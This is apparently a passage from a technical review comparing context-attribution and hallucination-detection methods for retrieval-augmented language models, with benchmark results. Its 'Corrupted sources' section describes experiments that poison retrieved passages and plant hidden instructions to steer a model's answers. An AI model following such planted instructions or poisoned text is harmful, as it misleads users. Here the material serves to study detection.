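*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds text that caused a model to write a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports the statement. Leave-one-out is a contributive method. If a model misreads a sentence and reports something false, removing that sentence should cause the largest drop in the false statement's probability, even though the sentence does not support it.

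A source with K passages requires K + 1 passes, which is slow for long documents and large models. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

- A language model reads text in order, so removing the tenth passage does not affect its calculations for the first nine. Reusing them should save about half the work, and in practice it made the procedure 1.6 times as fast.
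- The program can remove whole paragraphs first and then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. The drop for a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' drops.
- A small model can stand in for a large one. Drops computed with an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion version, and drops from a 1-billion version had a correlation of 0.88.

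Together, the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times as fast. The last result also gives some support for using a small scorer to check a large generator, at least within one model family. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates the same drops, with a mathematical guarantee on the accuracy of its estimates if the model has a property called stability.

ContextCite removes many sentences at once. It gives each sentence a 50% chance of staying in and records the answer's probability p with the sentences that remain. After repeating this at least 32 times, it fits a linear model that predicts log[p / (1 − p)] from which sentences were present, and uses each sentence's weight as its attribution score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits answers that depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 repetitions were enough for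 a source with 98 sentences. Across three datasets and two models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and several methods that need less computation.

In another experiment, Llama 3 8B judged whether its own answers were correct, reading either the whole source or only the sentences with the highest scores. It judged more accurately with the shorter text, so finding the sentences an answer depends on can make the answer easier to check.

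Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also remove one sentence at a time, but they measure the effect by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, summed over the answer's tokens, instead of the drop in probability. Their method found the sentence containing the answer more accurately than ContextCite and two other methods, by about 10.7% on average. When a model answered that a mosquito has two wings, the divergence was largest at the word "two". The divergence doesn't show whether removing a sentence made the answer more or less likely, but this matters less here than in detection, because the task is to rank sentences by their influence.

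Li and colleagues suggest marking an answer as having little evidence if every sentence in it has a divergence below 0.02 bits. Their two explanations are that the model answered from memory or that the passages are irrelevant. Another possibility is that the source contains the evidence more than once.

Some ways of interpreting the scores can instead make unsupported text look supported. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) discards negative drops, converts the rest into shares of their total, and credits every passage whose share is at least average. If any drop is positive, at least one passage must reach the average. An unsupported answer whose only positive drop is 0.01 nats would therefore appear to rest on a passage.

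### Repeated and divided evidence

Suppose two passages both state that the workshop opened in 1987. If the program removes either one, the year still appears in the other, so both drops are close to zero. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem with training data, where leave-one-out would pay nothing to either of two copyright owners whose works are nearly identical. The paper proposes the Shapley value instead, which averages an item's contribution over every order in which the items could be added.

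The table shows the score of each copy in an idealised case where the log-probability of "1987" is the same with one copy as with several, and removing them all lowers it by 3.69 nats. The column for random removals assumes a plain linear fit to a very large number of removals, with log-probability as the target.

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out | Random removals | Shapley value | Drop with all copies removed |
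|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 3.69 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 3.69 |

When passages are removed at random, a copy of a fact makes a difference only when all the other copies are missing. The chance of this is one in two with one other copy, but one in sixteen with four others. ContextCite should therefore handle a single duplicate much better than leave-one-out does, but it will also work poorly when many passages repeat a fact.

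Search results often overlap, which is a practical problem for methods based on each passage's separate effect. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) added near-duplicate passages to retrieved sources and found that these methods failed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied credit among cooperating AI agents and found that leave-one-out failed when every agent had an identical clone, because the clone could always do the missing agent's work.

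Test sets can underrepresent facts that appear more than once in a document. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark built by masking parts of document pages, selecting the part whose removal most raised the answer's perplexity, and discarding ambiguous cases. This process kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once but only 37% of those whose fact appeared more than once. An attribution method may therefore look more reliable on such a benchmark than on ordinary documents.

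Abbas and colleagues had the same difficulty. They first changed values in the text of the passages but not in the titles, and the original values left in the titles roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory.

Splitting evidence across passages usually has a milder effect. If a sentence combines two facts from different passages, removing one passage affects only the tokens of one fact. The largest drop from removing a single passage is then about half the drop from removing the whole source, and with five facts from five passages it is about a fifth. Bouke warns that this may lead a detector to wrongly flag supported sentences, and suggests dividing the source so that each piece of evidence stays together. But if a conclusion requires two passages, removing either may destroy the support, so each is credited with the full drop, and adding the two counts it twice.

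Removing the whole source avoids both problems because it removes every copy and every part at once. On RAGTruth, Bouke found that comparing predictions with and without the source was enough on its own to detect unsupported sentences with an AUC of 0.745, while leave-one-out drops reached about 0.71. Leave-one-out is more useful for showing a reviewer which passage to read.

### When the source contains too little

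Search may also return passages that do not answer the question. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, studied how such passages affect detection by perplexity. They measured perplexity only with the source in the input and did not compare it with perplexity without the source.

One experiment took answers to which a model had added one unsupported detail, such as a wrong name or date, and matched them with faithful answers of similar length, so that the two could not be told apart by length. Perplexity detected the altered answers well, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.91 across four models and two datasets.

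When the models wrote their own answers from a single retrieved passage, however, unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones in two of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The AUC was 0.285 for Gemma 3 4B on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen2.5 14B on SQuAD. With two passages, it rose to about 0.75 in both cases.

These figures are imprecise. Only 7 of the 100 Qwen answers were supported, and the 95% interval for Qwen's AUC runs from 0.069 to 0.398. Adding a passage also reduced the number of unsupported answers from 93 to 43, so the kinds of error probably changed.

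Ansari and Agrahari explain that a model can complete an answer from memory when the passage lacks the decisive fact, and such an answer is easy to predict. The second pass might help here. Suppose a remembered name has a probability of 0.90 with or without the source, while the source raises a supported but obscure name from 0.01 to 0.60. The remembered name has the lower perplexity, at 1.11 against 1.67, but the supported name has the larger shift, at 4.09 nats against zero. However, a supported name that the scorer already knew would also have a shift near zero, so the second pass would replace some missed errors with false alarms. Finding out which effect is larger would require running both passes on these answers.

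Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built a benchmark that could be used for such a test. It contains 3,344 questions, each with a pair of sources. One source contains the answer, and the other is nearly identical, but the key information is missing, vague or replaced with an irrelevant fact. Two postgraduate students checked the sources that a language model had rewritten.

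The experiment used the pairs to test whether models answer or abstain, not to compare probabilities. The 39 models were told to answer only from the source and otherwise to say that they did not know. Of these, 35 answered without enough evidence clearly more often than they abstained when the evidence was there. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, answered 29% of the questions with insufficient sources and declined 10% of those with sufficient ones. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the source did not contain it. Perplexity is likely to miss these true but unsupported answers.

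In this benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B answered 49% of the questions that had insufficient sources. Fasolino's compressed version of the same model refused every time when the passages were unrelated to the question. The prompts and questions differed, but the results suggest that a source on the right topic encourages a model to answer even when the source lacks the necessary fact. An unrelated document is therefore a poor substitute for an incomplete one when testing a detector.

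### Corrupted sources

Someone who can edit the passages can change what the model writes. Fasolino gave the Llama model three passages per question and used simple rules to change names, change numbers or insert a "not". The table shows the results as the number of altered passages rose. An answer counts as "fooled" if the model was right with the clean passages but not with the altered ones.

| Altered passages | Fooled | Answer contains a false value | Model declines to answer |
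|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The model failed to give the right value much more often than it repeated a false one. A refusal did not always mean that the model had rejected the false value, since more than half of the answers that repeated one also said that the information was insufficient.

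The experiment used only one model and 37 distinct questions, and the 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. It replaces an earlier version in which a programming error put an altered passage into the supposedly clean condition. Fasolino also withdrew a ranking of the three kinds of alteration, because the alteration rules often left the text unchanged.

Models do not always follow a false source. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B gave the answer stated in the source for 85% of questions when the source was accurate, but for only 30% when it had been rewritten to contradict real-world facts.

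If the generator does repeat the falsehood, the two-pass comparison will tend to classify it as supported. Suppose a tampered passage places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the answer repeats this. The passage might raise the probability of "Madrid" from 0.001 to 0.90, a shift of 6.80 nats, compared with only 0.02 for the correct answer "Paris" in the earlier example about France's capital. The false answer counts as supported because it matches the source, so even a perfect detector of unsupported text cannot protect against a poisoned source.

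If only one of three passages is false, even the correct label is unclear. The answer "Madrid" then agrees with one passage and contradicts the other two, and the disagreement is not visible in a single score for the whole source.

Attribution can at least show a reviewer where to look. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in sources to make a model give an answer the attacker chose. ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential part of the source more than 95% of the time. Genuine evidence can be just as influential, so a person still has to read the passage and compare it with an independent source. An attacker could also insert the same falsehood into several passages, which would lower each copy's score.

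## Detecting unsupported words from token probabilities and internal states

A reviewer can't tell from a single score for a long answer which words to doubt, so several methods score individual words or tokens. Some also use the scoring model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its predictions.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes an early method for scoring names, dates and numbers in summaries. It compares the probability of each such entity without the article (its prior probability) and with it (its posterior probability). The method hides only the entity, so the words after it also help to predict it. Annotators labelled 2,838 entities in 800 XSum summaries. About 30% did not follow from the article, and roughly half of these were true anyway. For example,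 one summary called Mr Juncker the European Commission President, a title the article never mentioned.

A simple classifier used both probabilities and whether the entity appeared in the article. It found unsupported entities with an F1 of 0.919, but just checking for the words in the article reached 0.917, while the two probabilities alone reached 0.748. The probabilities were more useful for telling true entities from false ones, where they raised F1 from 0.742 to 0.818.

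The two probabilities also came from different models. The model given the article had been trained on XSum, and when Cao and colleagues trained it on CNN/DM instead, many true additions became much less probable. Part of the article's apparent effect therefore came from knowledge in the XSum training data.

### A ratio of log-probabilities

REFIND, a method by Lee and Yu (2025), in *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, divides the two log-probabilities of a token instead of subtracting them. The result is the Context Sensitivity Ratio (CSR):

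CSR(token t) = log p(token t | source, question, prefix) / [ log p(token t | question, prefix) + ε ].

The constant ε is 0.00000001 and prevents division by zero. REFIND flags a token if its CSR is at or above a threshold δ. Lee and Yu tried δ values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Both log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio is normally positive. When the source makes a token more probable, the numerator moves towards zero and the ratio falls. The table uses the pottery and Paris examples and three further invented cases.

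| Token | Probability without source | Probability with source | Shift (nats) | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1987" | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.69 | 0.06 |
| "Moreno" | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.29 | 1.09 |
| A word the source does not affect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Paris" | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Later token of a long name | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| A very predictable word | 0.990 | 0.985 | −0.005 | 1.50 |

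A CSR below 1 means that the source made the token more probable, a CSR of 1 means that it made no difference, and a higher value means that it made the token less probable. Lee and Yu say that a higher CSR indicates a stronger influence of the retrieved text, but the formula gives the opposite for "1987". The source made the year forty times as probable, yet its CSR is only 0.06. The flagging rule still uses CSR in the right direction, because it flags the tokens that the source helped least.

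The ratio has a simple relation to the shift. Leaving out ε,

1 − CSR = shift / (−log p(token t | question, prefix)).

The denominator on the right is the upper limit on the shift, so 1 − CSR is the actual shift as a share of that limit. For "1987", this is 3.69 out of 3.91 nats, or 94%. For "Paris", it is 41%, even though the shift is tiny. The CSR therefore partly corrects for words that the scorer already expected without the source.

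The correction also magnifies noise. In the last row of the table, a fall of half a percentage point gives a higher CSR than the invented founder's. The constant ε causes a separate error. If the probability without the source rounds to exactly 1, the denominator becomes a tiny positive number and the CSR is zero or hugely negative, so the token passes even if the source contradicts it.

The thresholds look too low for finding single wrong words. With δ at 0.4, a word passes only if adding the source produces more than 60% of the possible gain, so a word with a probability of 0.50 without the source must have a probability above 0.76 with it. With δ at 0.1, that probability must be above 0.93. Any word whose probability stays the same when the source is added has a CSR of 1 and fails at every threshold tested. Many function words probably fail for this reason.

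### REFIND's results by language

Lee and Yu tested REFIND on Mu-SHROOM, a shared task in which research teams marked errors in language models' answers to questions in 14 languages. Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues (2025) point out in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* that the models had answered from parametric knowledge, without a source. REFIND then retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question to use as the source. The labels therefore mark factual errors, so if REFIND flags a true word because the passages don't mention it, that counts as a false alarm.

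The task's metric is intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters both flagged and labelled as wrong, divided by the number flagged or labelled as wrong. In one answer, "Chance the rapper debuted in 2011.", the year is wrong, and a retrieved passage dates his first mixtape to 2012. Flagging only the year gives an IoU of 1, while flagging the whole sentence gives 4/34, or 0.12.

The table compares REFIND with the system that Anschütz and colleagues entered. Their system uses GPT-4o to check each claim against Wikipedia and combines the result with a smaller model trained on the task's labels.

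| Language | REFIND | System by Anschütz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.374 | 0.478 |
| Basque | 0.407 | 0.524 |
| Czech | 0.276 | 0.387 |
| English | 0.353 | 0.525 |
| Finnish | 0.506 | 0.627 |
| French | 0.473 | 0.631 |
| German | 0.352 | 0.557 |
| Italian | 0.313 | 0.679 |
| Spanish | 0.215 | 0.374 |
| Mean | 0.363 | 0.531 |

REFIND's mean is higher than those of the two methods Lee and Yu chose for comparison. FAVA, which retrieves passages and rewrites the answer to match them, averaged 0.279, and a trained token classifier averaged 0.035.

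Flagging every character does almost as well as REFIND in REFIND's two best languages. According to Anschütz and colleagues, this baseline gets an IoU of 0.486 in Finnish and 0.454 in French, about 0.02 below REFIND in each. It scores well wherever errors take up much of the text. Lee and Yu attribute REFIND's results in these languages to the retrieved evidence, but REFIND would get the same results if its low thresholds led it to flag nearly everything. That would also explain why the scores in most languages hardly changed between thresholds.

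Lee and Yu took the probabilities computed without the source from the dataset, but computed the probabilities with the source using a new prompt that told the model to refer to the passages. Some of the change in a token's probability may therefore come from this instruction rather than from the source. The experiment is weak evidence that the CSR can locate errors, and a test with thresholds near 1 and one fixed prompt would be more informative.

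### Adding an estimate of parametric knowledge

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) combines two scores. One estimates how much the scorer's predictions depend on the source, and the other how much they depend on knowledge stored in its parameters. An answer is suspicious if the second score is high and the first is low.

For the first score, let P be the next-token distribution with the retrieved documents and Q the distribution with documents chosen at random. LUMINA measures the distance between P and Q by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which takes account of how similar the tokens are. It represents each token by its embedding, a list of numbers that the model uses for that token, and computes

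MMD² = E[k(A, A′)] + E[k(B, B′)] − 2E[k(A, B)].

Here A and A′ are embeddings of tokens drawn from P, B and B′ are embeddings of tokens drawn from Q, and E is the average over such draws. The similarity k of two embeddings is ½(1 + their cosine similarity). If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the formula reduces to half the squared distance between the average embedding under P and the average embedding under Q.

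If the source moves all the probability from one word to another, MMD² is 0.2 when the two words' embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and 1 when the similarity is 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2 in both cases. MMD therefore gives little weight to a switch between synonyms, which is sensible, but it would also give little weight to a change of date if the two years have similar embeddings.

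#### Layer-by-layer predictions

The second score uses the scorer's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Applying the final output step to an earlier layer's state gives a provisional prediction, a technique that researchers call the logit lens. LUMINA takes the token that the scorer finally ranks first and looks at how late in the layers it becomes probable:

rate = Σ over layers l of [ l × (1 − min(p_l / p_final, 1)) ] / Σ over layers l of [ l / H_l ].

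p_l is the probability of that token at layer l, p_final is its probability at the end, and H_l is the entropy of layer l's prediction. Both sums leave out the last layer.

In an invented example, a five-layer model gives a token a final probability of 0.8, and the entropy is 1 nat at each earlier layer, so the denominator is 10. The rate is 0.14 if the token's probabilities in the first four layers are 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and 0.76 if they are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Yeh and colleagues interpret the higher rate as greater use of parametric knowledge, because later layers added more information. However, a late prediction could also come from a difficult inference about the source. The researchers report that many of LUMINA's less easily explained errors occurred in tasks that need more reasoning.

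They tested four predictions to check the two scores. One was that the first score is higher when a model writes with retrieved documents than without them. All four held on average, but the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, so even very small differences would be statistically significant. The smallest test statistic was 6.2, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations if 65,000 tokens are split into two equal groups. These averages don't show whether the scores are right about a particular token.

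#### Combining the scores

LUMINA multiplies the rate by the probability of the answer's actual token divided by that of the top-ranked one. This gives the knowledge score. The token's suspicion score is then

0.5 × knowledge score − 0.5 × MMD².

LUMINA averages these token scores over the answer. It is a detector for whole responses, and Yeh and colleagues do not test how well it finds unsupported words.

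The formula handles contradictions poorly. If the source names the founder as Ortega and the answer says Moreno, MMD² is still high, as is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The multiplication also makes the knowledge score low, because Moreno is improbable compared with Ortega. Both effects make the wrong name look supported. This should be less common when the same model writes and scores the answer, since a model seldom writes a word it gives a low probability.

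The table shows the AUC for whole answers when each model scored its own output. ReDeEP is an earlier method based on the same idea, but it requires choosing particular layers and attention heads for each model and dataset. The entropy score measures the generator's uncertainty, adjusted for length.

| Model | RAGTruth: LUMINA | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: entropy | HalluRAG: LUMINA | HalluRAG: ReDeEP | HalluRAG: entropy |
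|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

LUMINA has a clear lead on RAGTruth with the Llama 2 models but no lead with the other two. With Mistral, another uncertainty score called Focus did slightly better, at 0.78. The HalluRAG figures are higher but come from very few answers. The published precision and recall values imply test sets of 79 answers per model, of which only 20, 12 and 10 contained unsupported text, so the AUC of 0.99, which is based on ten such answers, is imprecise.

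On RAGTruth, combining the two scores gave a better trade-off between precision and recall than either score alone for all four models. However, the comparison does not include the plain shift, so the gain over subtracting log-probabilities is unknown.

Many of LUMINA's misses came from averaging over whole answers. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify why LUMINA had accepted 50 flawed answers. GPT-5 attributed 64% of the cases to summaries that were mostly supported, where the supported text outweighed the error, and another 16% to wrong labels in the dataset.

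### Comparing internal states token by token

CORTEX, the method by Furumai and colleagues, does score individual tokens. It runs an open-weight scorer over the question and the answer, once with the source and once without it, and records the state of the last layer at each answer token. The first step is a subtraction:

Δh_i = state at token i with the source − state at token i without the source.

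The scorer computes its next-token probabilities from these final states, so Δh reflects some of the same information as the shift. It also contains much more, because each state is a long list of numbers. A trained classifier can learn which directions of change tend to accompany unsupported text, whereas a distance such as MMD discards the direction.

#### Correcting for the prefix

The second step deals with later tokens that change little because the answer's earlier tokens already give them away. Attention weights describe how strongly the scorer draws on each earlier token when it computes the current state. CORTEX uses them to estimate the influence of the source that arrives through the answer itself, and subtracts it:

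c_i = Δh_i − Σ over earlier answer tokens j of (attention from i to j × Δh_j).

Suppose each state is a single number. An answer repeats the year 1987, and the source changes the state at the second mention by only 0.2, so Δh is 0.2. The scorer gives attention weights of 0.6 and 0.2 to two earlier tokens, where the source changed the state by 4.0 and 1.0. The influence carried forward is 2.6, so c is 0.2 − 2.6 = −2.4. Now suppose the answer repeats the invented name "Moreno". Δh and the weights are the same, but the source changed the state at the earlier tokens by only 0.2 and 0.1. The influence carried forward is 0.14, so c is 0.06. The two repeated words have the same Δh but very different values of c.

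The correction can also mislead when an invented claim draws heavily on supported words, as in the earlier claim that Moreno trained in Seville. The influence carried forward would then be large even though the source never says that Moreno trained there.

#### Classification and smoothing

In the third step, a small neural network takes Δh and c and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each token. For RAGTruth, Furumai and colleagues trained it on 4,530 answers in which people had marked the unsupported spans. CORTEX can therefore check answers from a closed commercial model, but it needs labelled examples for training.

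The final step is the smoothing described earlier, which lowers isolated high scores but can also lower the scores of short spans. With the setting of 0.993, four adjacent tokens with scores of 0.9 end up below 0.3 when the surrounding tokens are almost certainly supported, while five such tokens end up at 0.7 or more. Many real errors are about this long, so the choice of threshold matters. Smoothing can still improve a ranking, because a score just below 0.3 remains far above those of the surrounding tokens.

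### How much the internal states add

Furumai and colleagues report AUC and average precision. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each unsupported token's position when all tokens are ranked from most to least suspicious. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of tokens that are unsupported. Average precision is stricter than AUC when unsupported tokens are rare, because a few false alarms near the top of the ranking lower it considerably.

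The table shows the range of results across three scorers (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) on RAGTruth's question-answering task. RAGLens and SAPLMA are trained detectors that use the scorer's internal states from a single pass with the source in the input.

| Method | AUC before smoothing | AUC after smoothing | Average precision before | Average precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORTEX | 0.90–0.92 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.55–0.59 |
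| RAGLens | 0.89–0.91 | 0.93 | 0.42–0.46 | 0.51–0.53 |
| SAPLMA | 0.88–0.89 | 0.92 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Log-probability with the source | 0.47 | – | 0.05 | – |

Before smoothing, CORTEX leads in both AUC and average precision. Once all the trained detectors use the same smoothing, RAGLens matches its AUC, and CORTEX leads only in average precision. The two are also close at deciding whether an answer contains any error, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.90 for RAGLens and 0.89 to 0.91 for CORTEX. These figures are not comparable with LUMINA's on RAGTruth, which also cover summaries and texts written from structured data.

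An experiment with Qwen added CORTEX's parts one at a time:

| Parts used | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Δh | 0.473 | 0.907 |
| Δh and c | 0.534 | 0.916 |
| Δh, c and smoothing | 0.594 | 0.937 |

With the same scorer and no smoothing, RAGLens had an average precision of 0.458. Subtracting the two states therefore gave only a small advantage over a good single-pass detector, and most of the improvement came from the later steps. The gain from c fits the explanation that it corrects for the prefix. But c also gives the classifier information about the states at earlier tokens, which could help for other reasons, such as errors occurring in runs. Adding an attention-weighted average of ordinary states to SAPLMA would help separate the two explanations.

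More importantly, the study does not compare CORTEX with a classifier trained on the shift in each token's log-probability between the passes with and without the source. It therefore does not show how much CORTEX gains from internal states over this much simpler signal. The log-probability baseline uses only the pass with the source. Its AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, shows that a token's probability is a poor guide on its own, but the baseline does not test the shift. A fair test would train the same kind of classifier on the shifts, correct them for the prefix with the same attention weights, and apply the same smoothing. If that classifier came close to CORTEX, the scorer would only need to return log-probabilities and attention weights.

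The results on HalluRAG are harder to interpret because GPT-4o labelled whole sentences, and Furumai and colleagues gave every token its sentence's label. If a sentence has one wrong date, its articles and correctly copied names also count as unsupported, so a detector that flags only the date appears to miss most of the error. Methods that spread high scores across a sentence do better with these labels. CORTEX's token-level AUC was 0.82 to 0.84. After smoothing, RAGLens had a higher average precision than CORTEX with two of the three scorers, at 0.77 against 0.75 with Qwen and 0.74 against 0.73 with Mistral.

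## Sentence-level detection compared with trained fact-checkers

Detectors such as CORTEX need labelled answers for training. A user without labels can compute the plain shift, averaged over each sentence, or download a trained verifier. Bouke compared these options by running the two-pass method and five verifiers on the same sentences and sources.

Two examples from an earlier version of his study illustrate the method. Language models had written overviews of local businesses from customer reviews and other data. One overview named sizzling rice soup and imperial shrimp as popular dishes, and a review mentioned both. Including the source raised that sentence's log-probability by an average of 3.52 nats per token. An overview of another business listed vegetarian, gluten-free and vegan dishes that its source never mentions, and the average shift was 0.09 nats per token.

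### Benchmarks, scorers and the split

RAGTruth, the main benchmark, contains summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data, in which people marked the unsupported spans. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) lists the six models that produced all of its responses: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. These models were all released by 2023, and newer ones may make different errors. TofuEval contains summaries of meeting transcripts, with each summary covering a given topic. Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024) assembled *RAGBench* from 12 question-answering datasets. Its answers were written mostly by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku and labelled by GPT-4.

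| Benchmark | Sources in the test | Sentences | Unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 240 | 1,591 | 213 (13%) |
| TofuEval | 20 | 973 | 187 (19%) |
| RAGBench | 210 | 1,194 | 309 (26%) |

RAGTruth has six answers for every prompt. If some were in the training data and others in the test data, a classifier could learn about a particular source and appear more accurate than it is. Bouke therefore assigned each source, with all its answers, to either the development set (60%) or the test set (40%). He trained classifiers and chose thresholds only on the development set. To estimate uncertainty, he redrew the test sources at random 2,000 times, and he calls a difference significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. The intervals for TofuEval are wide because its test set has only 20 meetings.

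The six scorers were three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The program cut sources at 1,800 tokens and answers at 256.

### Results on RAGTruth

The table gives the AUC for ranking sentences. The last column gives results for a small classifier that combines the shift with leave-one-out drops, divergences, perplexity and sentence length.

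| Scorer | Perplexity with the source | Two-pass score | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.602 | 0.717 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.663 | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.657 | 0.745 | 0.773 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.597 | 0.717 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.626 | 0.721 | 0.744 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.666 | 0.722 | 0.746 |

The second pass improves on perplexity by 0.056 to 0.120 with every scorer. Sentence length alone gives about 0.55, so the method is not just picking out long or short sentences. Making the Qwen scorer almost ten times as large adds only 0.028, so a small scorer seems to be enough for most of the benefit, provided it can use a source.

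With the 14B scorer, Bouke also tested each measure separately. The shift scored highest, at 0.745. The two Jensen–Shannon divergences, which also react to words not in the answer, scored 0.65 and 0.61, below perplexity (0.66), which needs a single pass. The comparison with no source reached 0.753 when it used both the shift and the divergence. Adding the leave-one-out measures, which required five more passes over the answer, raised this to 0.763.

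The trained combination found additions and contradictions about equally well, with AUCs of 0.770 and 0.777. Contradictions were not much easier to find because they copy wording from the source, which raises their average score. In the earlier version of the study, which used three smaller scorers, the AUC was 0.04 to 0.07 higher for contradictions than for additions.

The AUC was 0.800 for answers to questions, 0.775 for summaries and 0.736 for texts written from data. These figures are too uncertain to rank the three types of text, since only 37 of the unsupported sentences come from summaries.

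### Sentence scores and answer scores

ConSens gives one score to a whole answer. To see what this loses, Bouke ranked the same sentences twice, once by their own mean shift and once by the mean shift of the answer they came from. He also ranked whole answers, once by their mean shift and once by their lowest-scoring sentence. The table shows the AUCs with the 14B scorer.

| Benchmark | Sentences ranked by answer mean | Sentences ranked by own score | Answers ranked by mean | Answers ranked by lowest sentence |
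|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.690 | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.814 |
| TofuEval | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.608 | 0.697 |
| RAGBench | 0.535 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.643 |

Scoring by sentence was significantly better on all three benchmarks. The reported paired differences are 0.057, 0.033 and 0.071, which differ slightly from those in the table. On RAGTruth, the gain was significant with every scorer. This is the effect expected from dilution, but it is not a direct test of ConSens because the answer scores here include function words.

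The gain probably understates how much sentence scores help someone checking a particular answer. An answer score is the same for every sentence in the answer, so it cannot rank those sentences better than chance. It still reaches an AUC of 0.690 over the whole test set because most pairs of sentences come from different answers, and a low answer score helps identify answers that contain errors. An AUC computed only from pairs within the same answer would measure how well the method locates errors in an answer, and sentence scores should have a larger advantage on that measure.

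In *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG applications*, Verdha (2025) compared trained detectors and found a token-level model more effective than a sentence-level one.

Ranking an answer by its lowest-scoring sentence raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.814 on RAGTruth and by a similar amount on TofuEval. The difference was not significant on RAGBench, or on RAGTruth with the smaller scorers, so a 1.5B model should not be expected to reach 0.814. Furumai and colleagues, who judge an answer by its most suspicious token, suggest that some information about a whole answer may not appear in any single part of it.

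### Five verifiers on the same inputs

The verifiers differ in what they read and how their developers trained them:

- An entailment model compared the sentence with the source one chunk at a time.
- ContextCite, the attribution method based on random removals, needs no labels, like the two-pass score.
- AlignScore learned from 4.7 million examples of seven tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and question answering. According to *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), it normally splits a source into overlapping chunks of about 350 tokens and keeps the best match for each sentence.
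- MiniCheck learned from synthetic examples produced with GPT-4. To check each of them, a model has to verify several facts against several sentences of the source.
- The judge is a general language model with 14 billion parameters, prompted once for each sentence.

The table gives the sentence-level AUC of the best variant of each method. The two-pass score and the trained combination use the 14B scorer.

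| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Trained combination | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Two-pass score | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

On RAGTruth, the trained combination was significantly better than the entailment model and ContextCite. It was level with AlignScore (0.765) and MiniCheck (0.792) when those read the source one chunk at a time. MiniCheck scored 0.831 when it read the whole source, and both this version and the judge were significantly better than the combination. On TofuEval, AlignScore also beat the combination, and the judge beat it by 0.17.

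Bouke concludes that the training-free score matches verifiers that process one chunk at a time, but the tests he reports for this comparison used the trained combination, which needs labelled sentences and seven passes. The untrained score is 0.047 below the chunk-by-chunk MiniCheck. That version of MiniCheck is also at a disadvantage, because it processes each chunk separately and misses evidence spread over two chunks. The comparison with the full-source MiniCheck matters more to a user choosing a detector.

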